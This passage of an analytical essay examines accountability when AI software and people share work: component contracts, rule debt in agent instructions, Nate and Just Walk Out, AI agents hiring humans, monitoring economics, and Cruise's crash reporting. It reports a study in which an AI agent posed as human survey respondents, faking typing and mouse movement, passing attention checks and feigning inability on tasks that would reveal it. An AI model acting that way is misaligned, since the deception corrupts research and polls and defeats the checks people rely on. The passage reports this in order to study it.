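In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite diagnosis. They argue that AI supply chains have too little modularity, so engineers cannot easily identify, isolate and correct a failure. For instance, when one model's output becomes another model's training data, an error can spread without leaving a clear trail. By this standard, a car with separate tyres, brakes and software should be easier to investigate than many chatbots.

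Engineers can make the most of such separation by writing a contract for each component. In this technical sense, a contract says that if certain assumptions hold, the component guarantees a certain result. Call the contracts *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, the expected operating conditions *E*, and the safety property of the whole system *P*. Suppose the engineers have shown that

*E* and *C*₁ and … and *C*ₙ together imply *P*.

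If *P* then fails, either the conditions were outside *E* or at least one component broke its contract, and a good enough log will show which. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) presents a method for tracing the broken guarantee from a log of the failure back to the responsible component. The method checks only the conditions that bear on that failure, because a log may also contain unrelated errors that would waste the engineers' time.

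The tyre crash differs from this case because every contract held and *P* still failed. Together, the contracts never implied that the car would stop in time. Anyone who compared them could have seen this before the crash, since the carmaker assumed 3 mm of tread and the depot guaranteed only 1.6 mm.

*ECM Contracts* (2026) tested whether people can spot such conflicts from the interfaces alone. Independent annotators read 15 descriptions of pairs of robot software modules, which gave only the declared interfaces, and judged whether each pair would fail and how. Some pairs had a documented fault, and others served as controls. For three types of conflict, the annotators got all six cases right: one mismatch between coordinate systems, two pairs in which both modules claimed the same hardware, and three with incompatible requirements for message delivery. Six cases is a small sample, and the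 method can only find conflicts over things that the interfaces mention. Annotators could not detect a conflict over tread, for example, if the depot's contract did not mention it.

In *Trust by design*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) aim to derive the properties of a whole system from those of its parts. They present a case study and leave the full theory to later work.

Clear interfaces also have practical advantages over informal human work. A depot can give a warranty on tread depth because both sides can measure it. Each handover can leave a dated record, whereas a driver who glances at the tyres and decides they look fine leaves none. Organisations already keep some records about people outside the organisation. In a survey for *Accountability Capture* (2025), 41% of responses reported recording information about users of an algorithmic system and 29% about employees of other organisations.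 Only 9% reported doing so for other people affected by the results, a group that would include the cyclist.

Such records can have unwelcome uses too. *Accountability Capture* mentions that Amazon used sales records from its marketplace to find profitable products and launch competing ones. Companies that are both partners and rivals therefore have a reason to share as little as possible. Uber and Waymo will be in that position once Waymo opens its own app in Austin and Atlanta.

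Records also need somebody to interpret them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises people looking for faults in AI programming systems to check the test equipment before blaming the AI. Software may propose a cause, but a named person should make any decision that assigns responsibility to an organisation. Agreement among several automated readers does not seem enough, since they may all make the same mistake.

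Interfaces thus make a fault easier to find when the harm involves a breach of a written, measurable term, but harder to find when every part meets its terms or the evidence is spread across companies whose records don't match. For example, if the depot identifies cars by number plate and the software company by an internal code, someone has to match the two before they can link a tyre to a crash. Someone must also have the right to see both sets of records. Otherwise, each company can blame another, a tactic that *No One to Blame* (2026) calls "blame deflection" and distinguishes from the gradual dilution of accountability among many parties.

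### Why sign-off may stay behind

Finding the faulty part doesn't settle who has to answer for the whole. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) offer a theory of where that duty ends up when AI agents take a request and pass pieces of the work to other companies' software. Such agents make it cheap to combine many suppliers, so standard economics predicts that companies will do less of the work themselves. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that this holds only for some kinds of work, because the *interface boundary*, where a user starts a task and software decides who gets the work, can move while the accountability boundary stays where it is.

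Whether responsibility can move with the work depends on verification cost and responsibility transferability. *Verification cost* is what it takes to establish that a result is correct, complete and defensible. *Responsibility transferability* is how far contracts, professional rules or normal practice allow someone else to take over the duty to answer for the result. A result can be easy to check even when responsibility for it can't be transferred. For example, a lawyer can confirm every citation in a brief but remains responsible for filing it, no matter who found the citations.

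| Strategy | When the theory predicts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component: buy or sell the work as a separate service | Results are cheap to check and responsibility can move | Extracting data from documents |
| Integrated: keep evidence, review and sign-off together | Results are costly to check, or responsibility cannot move | Signing off an audit |
| Dual-track: separate some tasks and keep the core together | A service contains both kinds of work | Drafting a legal document and filing it |

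Suppose a company uses software to extract the supplier, date and amount from each of 10,000 invoices. Extraction is suitable as a component because an employee can compare a sample of 200 with the originals in about seven hours, at two minutes each, and the software vendor can promise a maximum error rate and redo the work if it misses the target.

An auditor who uses the same data has to decide whether the company's accounts are sound. Checking that the extracted amounts match the invoices isn't enough, because an invoice may be false or belong to another year, and others may be missing. The auditor has to judge how much evidence is enough and how large an error would matter, and a reviewer must be able to follow the reasoning. Professional rules also prevent the auditor from passing responsibility for the conclusion to a software company. The auditor can still buy extraction or a tool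 that flags odd payments, but keeps the evidence and makes the final decision. Hydari and Muzaffar write that an audit conclusion without supporting documents has no value at all.

These boundaries can shift. Certification, warranties or insurance may let a buyer rely on work it could not easily check. A serious failure can reduce that reliance by showing that the work was harder to check than anyone thought.

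Hydari and Muzaffar predict that a company will build up *rule debt* if it buys work as a component when it should have kept control of the evidence and review. The name comes from "technical debt", the future repair work that programmers create by taking shortcuts. Suppose a company's payment software used to send every invoice above $5,000 to a manager, under a rule with an owner, a test record and a history of changes. An employee then writes that rule into an AI agent's instructions, and a colleague copies it and raises the limit to $10,000. When an auditor asks which limit applied in March, nobody knows. The debt is the work of finding all such rules, testing them and reconciling them with official policy.

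Instructions to an AI agent are in writing, whereas human clerks have always followed some unwritten rules. But old instructions help only if someone saved them and recorded when the agent used them, while a clerk can be questioned later.

The theory is plausible, but Hydari and Muzaffar did not test it statistically. They chose contrasting cases to illustrate it, rated each case themselves, and state that these are not empirical tests. Muzaffar works at Ensi.ai, an AI company, and so may have a professional interest in how such firms divide their services. The theory predicts integration whenever checking is costly or responsibility cannot be transferred, so the prediction is easy to satisfy. Following many services over time would give stronger evidence of whether companies keep control where the theory predicts they will.

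### Dividing a driverless ride

Hydari and Muzaffar mostly discuss office work, but they say the theory may also cover autonomous systems whose results somebody must certify or take responsibility for. A driverless ride is a good candidate. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber, Waymo, the carmaker and the depot each do some work that is easy to check and some that is not.

| Part of the ride | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
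|---|---|---|
| App | Fare, time and pickup point | Whether the pickup point was a safe place to stop |
| Driving software | Whether the car arrived | Whether it drove safely on the way |
| Vehicle maker | Braking distance on a test track | Braking with every combination of wear and weather |
| Depot | Cleanliness, battery charge and tread depth | Whether a repair left a sensor slightly out of line |

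Driving is not a good component in the way that cleaning and charging are, because a completed trip reveals little about how close the car came to hitting someone. The company that answers for the driving therefore needs to control the evidence about it, including some from the depot. An outside mechanic can replace a sensor, but the driving company should set the test that the sensor must pass and keep the result, because its software relies on the sensor.

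*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. In the tyre crash, the depot contributed the worn tyres, but it followed its contract and may never have heard of the 3 mm limit. The carmaker stated the limit but had no control over maintenance. The software company relied on a braking figure without making sure that the tyres could achieve it. Whoever set the depot's standard could have prevented the crash most easily, by changing one number. If Uber set that standard and only Waymo knew the carmaker's limit, neither could have made the change without talking to the other.

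The public need not wait for the companies to settle responsibility among themselves. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which involved several companies, the US government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating victims. Four years later, Thompson noted, investigations and court cases had not fully settled who was to blame. A city could similarly require one company to first explain any crash, and leave the division of costs to contracts and the courts.

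Rides with human drivers also involve an app, a carmaker and often a mechanic, but the driver can combine what each of them knows separately. A driver who felt the car slide yesterday can slow down today and book a tyre change without any company sharing data. Driving software could estimate the tyres' grip and leave more room, but only if its engineers thought of it. To get the tyres replaced, the depot would have to receive a message and have someone with the authority to act on it.

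Correcting the contract to 3 mm would fix the original mismatch, but rule debt could bring it back. Suppose a depot manager tells an AI scheduling agent to skip tyre checks on busy weekends for any car that passed the week before. The contract still requires 3 mm and the maintenance log shows no failed checks, but cars can now go out with less than 3 mm. Unless the depot keeps the manager's instructions to the agent with its maintenance records, an investigator may see that a check is missing but be unable to tell who decided to skip it.

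## Knowing whether a person or a machine did the work

Anyone investigating a failure has to know whether a person or a machine did the work before they can ask useful questions. If a person was driving a car that hit a cyclist, the police will want to know whether the driver was watching the road, what training they had, and whether they had a reason to hurry. If software was driving, the useful questions are which version was running, whether its tests included a cyclist who stops suddenly, and why its engineers let it brake so late. A software failure may also need a faster response, since other cars may be running the same faulty software.

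On a street, an empty driver's seat shows that a machine is driving. Most work done behind an interface leaves no such sign, and some people have profited by passing off human work as a machine's, or a machine's work as human.

### People passed off as software

Nate was a shopping app that promised to buy an item from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it could do this "without human intervention", apart from a few "edge cases". In April 2025, US prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the true rate of automation was "effectively zero percent". According to the indictment, hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

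Nate measured how much of the work its software was doing. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the "automation rate dashboard" and told employees to keep the rate secret, sometimes calling it a trade secret. He also allegedly had investors' orders moved to the front of the queue, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). An investor who tested the app and received the correct item could not have told from this whether a person or the software had placed the order.

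The alleged victims are Nate's investors, not its shoppers. A shopper who received the right shoes lost little, although a stranger would have handled their address and payment details. Investors were paying for the prospect of Nate growing without hiring. But if a contractor needs six minutes for each order, a million orders take 100,000 hours of paid work.

MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December that Saniger had pleaded not guilty and that the court had released him on a $250,000 bond. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is also suing him and wants to bar him from serving as a company officer or director. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) puts the money raised at over $42 million. Both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, and the criminal court had set a status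 conference for 5 November. The law firm Quinn Emanuel called Saniger's the first case about false AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement.

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops are a harder case because the company may not have said anything false. Cameras and sensors track what shoppers take from the shelves, and shoppers get their receipts after they leave. According to the news site The Information, as quoted by Retail Insight Network, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50. Amazon (2024) denied that the shops relied on people watching remotely. It said its staff label shopping data to improve the software but do not watch live video to generate receipts.

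Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024) in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* that the software estimates how confident it is about who took what. If its confidence falls below a threshold, a person may check the recording, and people also check some of the cases close to it. Kumar said that people review a very small share of sessions before the receipt goes out, but would not give the figure. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high. He said staff had labelled a large share of early sessions in the big shops, but to train the software, not while it was producing receipts.

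These statements can all be true. A person can check a recording without watching live, and can label a session for training without changing the receipt. But a shopper wrongly charged for a yogurt needs to know whether anyone looked at that particular session before the charge, and no overall percentage can tell them. (Robotaxi companies are similarly quiet about how often people help their cars.)

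Sending the doubtful cases to people also distorts any comparison between people and software. Suppose the software handles 950 of 1,000 receipts alone and gets 19 wrong, or 2%, while people check the 50 hardest and get 5 wrong, or 10%. The people look five times worse, even if the software would have got half of those 50 wrong. To make a fair comparison, Amazon would have to record both whether a session went to a person and why.

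### Software passed off as people

Mechanical Turk's customers pay for human work, but its workers can use chatbots. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers there to summarize the abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes, which showed when a worker had pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognize machine-written summaries. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, the task suited chatbots unusually well, and the figure is now mainly of historical interest. The study still shows that a worker's ID can correctly identify who was paid without showing whether that person or a model wrote the summary.

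Two years later, *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) described an AI agent that completed entire online surveys without a human worker. The agent played a person of a given age, education and background, and its answers were consistent with that character. It paused as if reading, moved the mouse as a person would, and typed one letter at a time, making and correcting errors. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who click without reading. Westwood also gave it tasks that a language model can do easily but almost no person can, and it generally pretended that it couldn't do them.

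Attention checks failed because they are designed to catch bored people who skip the instructions, and a language model reads all of them. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 US election, between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. These results show what such an agent can do to a poll, not how many respondents in real polls are machines.

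### Agents that hire people

The customer can also be a machine. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs, choose workers and pay them. Semafor mentioned an offer of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, and an agent that paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low at a convention it was helping to run. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the platform's own count of more than 776,000 people signed up by July.

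The amount of work on offer was much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every publicly visible listing on 20 February and found 303. The site's homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties", which was exactly the number of openings in those listings, since one listing can hire hundreds of people.

Mehta and Deshkumar then looked at who had posted the listings. RentAHuman's server gives each poster a code based on how they connect. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the website, 52 through a key for programs, and 47 through a connection built for AI agents. Yet the site's poster-type field was set to "human" for 300 of them, including all 99 that came through the key or the agent connection, so workers had no reliable way to tell what was hiring them. The number of listings posted by AI could be higher or lower than 99, because a person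 can use a key for programs and an AI agent can operate an ordinary browser.

Even with a correct label, a worker would not know who wanted the job done. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reproduces a listing in which an agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona. The request may well have come from David. But an agent can also act on its developer's standing instructions, a mistaken plan of its own, or text that an outsider has planted for it to read, and the worker would see the same listing in every case.

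JURIST describes how a stalker could tell an agent to find out someone's daily routine. The agent could pay one worker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house. None of the workers would know what the errands were for, so questioning any one of them would reveal little. Police would need a record connecting all three errands to the same account and the same original instruction.

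The example is hypothetical, but Mehta and Deshkumar classed 12 of the 303 listings as reconnaissance or verification work that could help an attacker. They also wrote seven screening rules that flagged 52 suspicious listings with one false alarm. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings by hand. Rules that examine one listing at a time would also miss a plan split across listings that each look harmless.

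A company can remain the legal employer even when an AI agent does the hiring. Andon Labs, a company that experiments with AI-run businesses, gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco to manage. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed 20 candidates by phone and made offers, and the founders told Good Morning America that they only watched. But Fortune (2026) reported that the two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs. When Luna later recommended dismissing a worker, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The worker could therefore question the company about the dismissal, even though a machine had proposed it.

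RentAHuman's workers are in a weaker position. JURIST points out that the other party to their contract could be the AI agent's developer, the account owner or the platform. Who is bound by the contract may even change after the job. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, a customer who approves an unauthorised act afterwards can become bound by it, and a court might apply the same idea to AI agents that make purchases, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*.

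### When only the result matters

Customers who get what they ordered have no reason to care who or what produced it if they can easily check the whole result and will never need an explanation. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked is equally valid whether a person or a machine found it. Likewise, it does not matter who or what typed a copy of a receipt if the customer can compare it with the original. Labeling work as human or machine-made can even do harm in such cases by prejudicing whoever judges it. An employer comparing two translations might reasonably hide who or what produced them until the scoring is over.

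The objection fails for surveys because a thousand plausible answers from a language model do not show what a thousand voters think. It also fails for driving, since a car can complete a trip despite several near misses. And it fails for Nate's investors, who were paying for a way of doing the work.

Checking each worker's accuracy may not be enough, even for simple tasks, if the customer relies on the workers being independent. Suppose a company asks three workers whether a photograph shows a stop sign and takes the majority answer. If each worker is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. If all three secretly ask the same chatbot, which is also right 90% of the time and gives them all the same answer, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Checking one worker's accuracy would not reveal the difference,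 because each worker is still right 90% of the time.

### Disclosure, logs and identifiers

The simplest remedy is to tell the customer whether a person or a machine is doing the work, as Uber does when it offers a rider a Waymo. A general notice that "people or AI may process your request" is much less useful because it doesn't show which of them handled the request that went wrong.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This seems to cover an agent that messages a worker it is hiring. Companies must also disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is used to recognise their emotions. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but gave providers of generative systems already on the market a few extra months to start marking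 the systems' output in a form that software can detect.

Article 50 also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. That exception is sensible for accountability because readers then have someone to question. But the article requires disclosure only of work done by AI, not by people, so it would not have required Nate to tell shoppers that people were typing in their orders.

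Disclosure to the customer is too coarse for an investigator when people and software share a job. The company also needs to record who or what performed each step. For the disputed yogurt, such a log might look like this:

| Step | Performer | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Match the yogurt to a shopper | Software | Version, and confidence of 62% against a threshold of 80% |
| Check the recording | Person | Reviewer's ID, the clip and the software's suggestion |
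| Decide whether to charge | Person | Whether the reviewer changed the suggestion, and how long they took |
| Charge the card | Software | Version, amount and time |

Without the details in the third line, the log would show that a person made the decision, even if the reviewer approved the software's suggestion in half a second without watching the clip.

AI agents that deal with strangers need identifiers that work across companies. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving one to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions. RentAHuman's account codes are a crude version of this. The server assigns them, so a poster cannot choose the code for a human. But they identify only the type of connection and the account, and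 an account in a false name does not show who is responsible. Since nobody can sue an agent, its identifier has to lead to a person or company that a court can reach.

Identifiers also don't stop an agent from posing as a person without an identifier. To prevent that, a survey company would have to verify its human respondents, for example by asking for identity documents. Some honest people would refuse, particularly if the survey asked about drug use or their immigration status. Interviewing people face to face avoids the need for documents, but costs far more than an online survey.

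## Monitoring people and monitoring machines

An investigator who knows whether a person or software was driving still has to find out how well they drove, and that depends on what was recorded. A company can watch how people work, which is *behaviour monitoring*, or check how the work turned out, which is *outcome monitoring*. Uber monitors outcomes when it asks riders for a rating. A dashboard camera monitors behaviour when it records a driver looking at a phone, whether or not a crash follows.

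In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi explained when monitoring behaviour works and when monitoring outcomes works. To monitor behaviour, a manager has to know which actions lead to a good result. The steps in a tin can factory are well understood, so a supervisor can check that workers follow them. To monitor outcomes, a manager has to be able to measure the result. The owner of a clothes boutique may not know what makes a good sales assistant, but can count the sales. Neither method works well in a research laboratory, and Ouchi thought such places rely instead on choosing people who share their values.

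In *Control: Organizational and Economic Approaches* (1985), Kathleen Eisenhardt studied whether specialty shops paid their sales staff a salary, which rewards behaviour, or a commission, which rewards outcomes. Salaries were more common where managers could define the job in advance and had few enough staff to watch. Eisenhardt also considered luck, since a commission exposes staff to things they do not control, such as rain that keeps customers at home.

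Outcome monitoring works for much of a taxi ride, since anyone can check the fare and the arrival time, but it works badly for safety. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so a driver who covers 50,000 miles a year would have to work for nearly 1,700 years, on average, before one death occurred. Employers therefore watch speed, hard braking and working hours, which helps only to the extent that these cause crashes.

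### Moral hazard

People may take less care when somebody else bears the cost and cannot see how careful they were. Economists call this *moral hazard*. For example, a trucker who drives a company's truck too fast gets a longer lunch, while the company pays for extra fuel and engine wear. The company could tie the trucker's pay to results, but results also depend on traffic and weather, and most people want higher pay for taking on that risk.

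Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) how better information eases this problem. For an employer who cares only about average profit, the best pay scheme satisfies

`1/u′(s) = λ + μ · f_a(x, y | a) / f(x, y | a)`

Here *s* is the worker's pay, *u*′(*s*) is how much the worker values one more dollar, *x* is the result, *y* is any other signal, and *a* is the worker's effort. *f* is the probability of observing *x* and *y* together, and *f_a* is how fast that probability changes as effort rises. The constants λ and μ are set so that the worker accepts the job and has a reason to make the effort. The fraction *f_a*/*f* is high for observations that effort makes more likely, and pay should be higher when they occur. If the fraction changes with *y*, the employer can improve the contract by using *y*, however noisy it is.

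The signal can be something the worker doesn't control. Suppose an accident closes the highway on 5% of days, making every driver late. On other days, a careful driver is late 5% of the time and a careless one 25%. If the employer knows only who was late, the careful driver is late on 9.75% of days and the careless one on 28.75%, about three times as often. If the employer also knows when the highway was closed and ignores those days, the careless driver is late five times as often. The same penalty for lateness then distinguishes better between the two drivers, and the careful one is penalized less often for bad luck.

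### What monitoring did to human drivers

On-board computers gave trucking companies a much better record of how drivers used their trucks. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) examines the effect using US government surveys of trucks from 1987 and 1992, when the computers were spreading. Before that, one answer to moral hazard was to have drivers own their trucks, since an owner pays for the damage done by fast driving. Baker and Hubbard expected driver ownership to fall where companies could monitor the driving instead. It did fall more in the kinds of haulage where more trucks had computers, especially on long hauls. This pattern fits well with the theory that better records shift ownership, and with it the cost of damage, from drivers to companies. However, companies chose whether to install the computers, so this was not an experiment.

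In *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (2021), Meng Liu, Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Dowlatabadi matched Uber and taxi trips in New York by start, destination and time, so that the best route was the same for both. On airport trips with a metered fare, taxi drivers covered about 8% more distance than Uber drivers, and even more with passengers from out of town. The detours usually made the trip slower, so the drivers were not taking them to avoid traffic. There was no difference on airport trips with a flat fare, where a detour earns nothing, or on short trips within Manhattan, where a taxi driver can quickly find another passenger.

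Uber drivers knew that the app recorded the route and that the rider could complain or leave a bad rating. The study cannot show how much each of these mattered. But some drivers switched from taxis to Uber, and their behaviour changed too, which makes it less likely that Uber merely attracted more honest drivers.

Monitoring worked less well when the US government required it of truckers. Federal rules let most of them drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and then require 10 hours off. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to cheat. In December 2017 the government began requiring most of them to use an electronic logging device, or ELD, which records the truck's movements using data from its engine.

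Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller examined the results in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021), using federal records of roadside inspections and crashes. Most of the largest carriers already had the devices, so the researchers could compare these carriers with smaller ones that installed the devices because of the law. Violations of the hours rules fell sharply among the smaller carriers. Crashes did not fall, and inspectors caught more of these carriers' drivers speeding and driving unsafely in other ways. The likely reason is that drivers who could no longer hide an extra hour of driving tried to cover the same distance in less time.

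Crashes are rare enough that the researchers could have missed a small improvement. Even so, the result is a good warning about monitoring one behaviour as a stand-in for an outcome. The government wanted fewer tired drivers in order to reduce crashes, but the device recorded only hours, and drivers could make up the time in ways it did not record.

Electronic logs have not ended cheating either. In November 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, removed 133 devices from its approved list in a crackdown on violations of the hours rules. This was the most it had ever removed at once, according to Lockridge (2026), *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, responded by calling for a new way of approving the devices.

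### What changes when software drives

Driving software does not profit from detours or get sleepy after 11 hours. Engineers can also use the car's sensor records to replay a crash with a new version of the software and see whether it would brake sooner, but they cannot return a human driver to the seconds before a crash.

Engineers can even test the software on crashes it wasn't involved in. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. Waymo built and ran these simulations itself, and nobody can be sure how other people on the road would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

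Moral hazard remains, but it moves to the company, which decides how much testing to do, when to release an update and what to tell the authorities. The company saves money or time by taking less care over these decisions, most of which a regulator cannot see, and it holds the records that would show whether it did so. A trucker could falsify a paper log, but after a crash police could still examine the skid marks and question witnesses. When a driverless car misinterprets a collision, the best evidence of why is usually on the company's computers.

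### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, according to Local News Matters (2024). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath, and the car dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which triggered its programmed response of moving out of traffic.

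The next day, Cruise staff briefed several government agencies, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issued Cruise's permits. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff did not mention it in the meetings. They meant to let the video show it, but a poor internet connection seems to have kept officials from seeing the whole recording clearly. The California department said it saw only the part up to the car's first stop, but Cruise disputed this.

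Cruise's written reports to NHTSA described the crash but left out the dragging, an omission that a bad connection cannot explain. A human hit-and-run driver had caused the first impact, so someone who read only about that impact would probably have blamed that driver for everything. The software alone was responsible for the dragging, which made it the part of the crash a safety regulator most needed to know about.

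California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service throughout the country. It recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned in November. The financial penalties came later:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
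| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

NHTSA fined Cruise for reports that failed to disclose the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The Justice Department's case was criminal. Cruise accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors do not pursue the charge as long as the company keeps to certain terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The agreement lasts three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise also had to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes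 prosecution* cited Cruise's prompt internal investigation and its offer of cooperation as reasons for the lenient treatment.

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, and General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Fines of that size would hardly deter a company from hiding a serious flaw. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. But California could take the permits away only because it found out about the dragging.

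### What companies must report

Cruise had to file its written reports with NHTSA under the agency's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. The order is still in force, but a 2025 amendment loosened it. Companies now have five days instead of one to file a first report on the worst crashes, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

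NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current duties. A company must report a crash within five days if its automated driving system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and

- someone died or went to hospital,
- an airbag deployed,
- a vehicle needed towing, or
- the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

Companies must report lesser crashes by the middle of the following month. These include crashes likely to cause more than $1,000 in damage, and less costly ones in which the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Under the 30-second rule, a company must still report a crash if its software handed control to a person just before the impact. The duty to report also begins with an allegation, so a company cannot wait to confirm the facts. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year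 on automated driving systems, slightly more than half of them within five days.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order exempts near misses, so it covers outcomes and very little behaviour. It also doesn't require companies to report mileage, so anyone calculating a company's crash rate per mile has to get the mileage from the company or from a state that collects it. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare technologies, and can ask for mileage when it opens an investigation.

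Some people who commented on the order wanted independent checks of what companies report. NHTSA refused, saying that checks would delay the reports and add to their cost. It does compare them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. That should catch a crash that a company fails to report, but it may not catch an omission like Cruise's, because the police may know that a woman was badly hurt without knowing what the software did after the first stop. To check that, NHTSA would have to request the full recording, which it has the power to do. It could automatically require recordings for the small number of crashes that put someone in hospital, without requiring them for minor crashes.

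NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### Driverless miles in a trucker's log

Trucking companies that use both people and software have a different problem, because their logs were designed for human drivers. An ELD's engine data does not show whether a person or software is driving, so the device may count a driverless trip towards some person's 11 hours. On 3 December 2026, Samsara, which sells fleet-management software, announced a tool called ELD Mode Management to address this. *Samsara推ELD模式管理工具 支持自动驾驶混编车队* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that the tool identifies the stretches an automated system drove and flags them so that safety staff can process them in batches. The log then records those stretches as autonomous operation, and they do not count towards a driver's hours.

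It works with trucks that use systems from Aurora, Kodiak AI and PlusAI. Atlas Energy Solutions, which helped develop the logging feature, plans to have 100 driverless Kodiak trucks by mid-2027. Federal regulators have not yet issued a full set of rules for driverless trucks, so companies are fitting the trucks into a system built to keep people from driving while tired.

This is a sensible fix, since software needs no rest. But a company whose driver has run out of hours could gain by recording the last 60 miles as driverless, just as truckers once gained by changing a paper log. An inspector could catch this by comparing the ELD with the automated system's own record of when it was running, if the company has to hand over both. A person who watches the system from the cab is still working, even if the software is driving.

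Samsara's update also lets a company set the sensitivity of event detection separately for each type of vehicle, and see safety scores for the whole fleet on one screen. Different settings may be reasonable, because a loaded truck and a van brake differently, but they can also make comparisons between people and software meaningless. Suppose the threshold for hard braking is 4 metres per second squared for software and 3 for human drivers. If both brake at 3.5 equally often, only the human drivers lose points.

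Heavy Duty Trucking's *PrePass, Kodiak Connect Driverless Trucks to Roadside Enforcement* (2026) reports that in September the weigh-station service PrePass and Kodiak announced a system that lets enforcement agencies verify a driverless truck's inspection data and decide whether it may pass a roadside checkpoint without stopping. An officer who lets a human trucker pass without stopping loses the chance to notice slurred speech or red eyes. A driverless truck has no driver to check, so the officer loses less by letting it pass, as long as the data about its brakes and tyres are accurate.

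### How many miles prove that a car is safer?

Outcome monitoring is hopeless for deaths when the performer is one person, but a fleet can cover in a week what a driver covers in several lifetimes. The question is how far it has to go. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a rate *r* per mile. The chance of none in *m* miles is then *e*^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is below the human rate, we need a deathless run so long that a fleet no better than people would manage it at most 5% of the time:

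`m = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 250 million miles`

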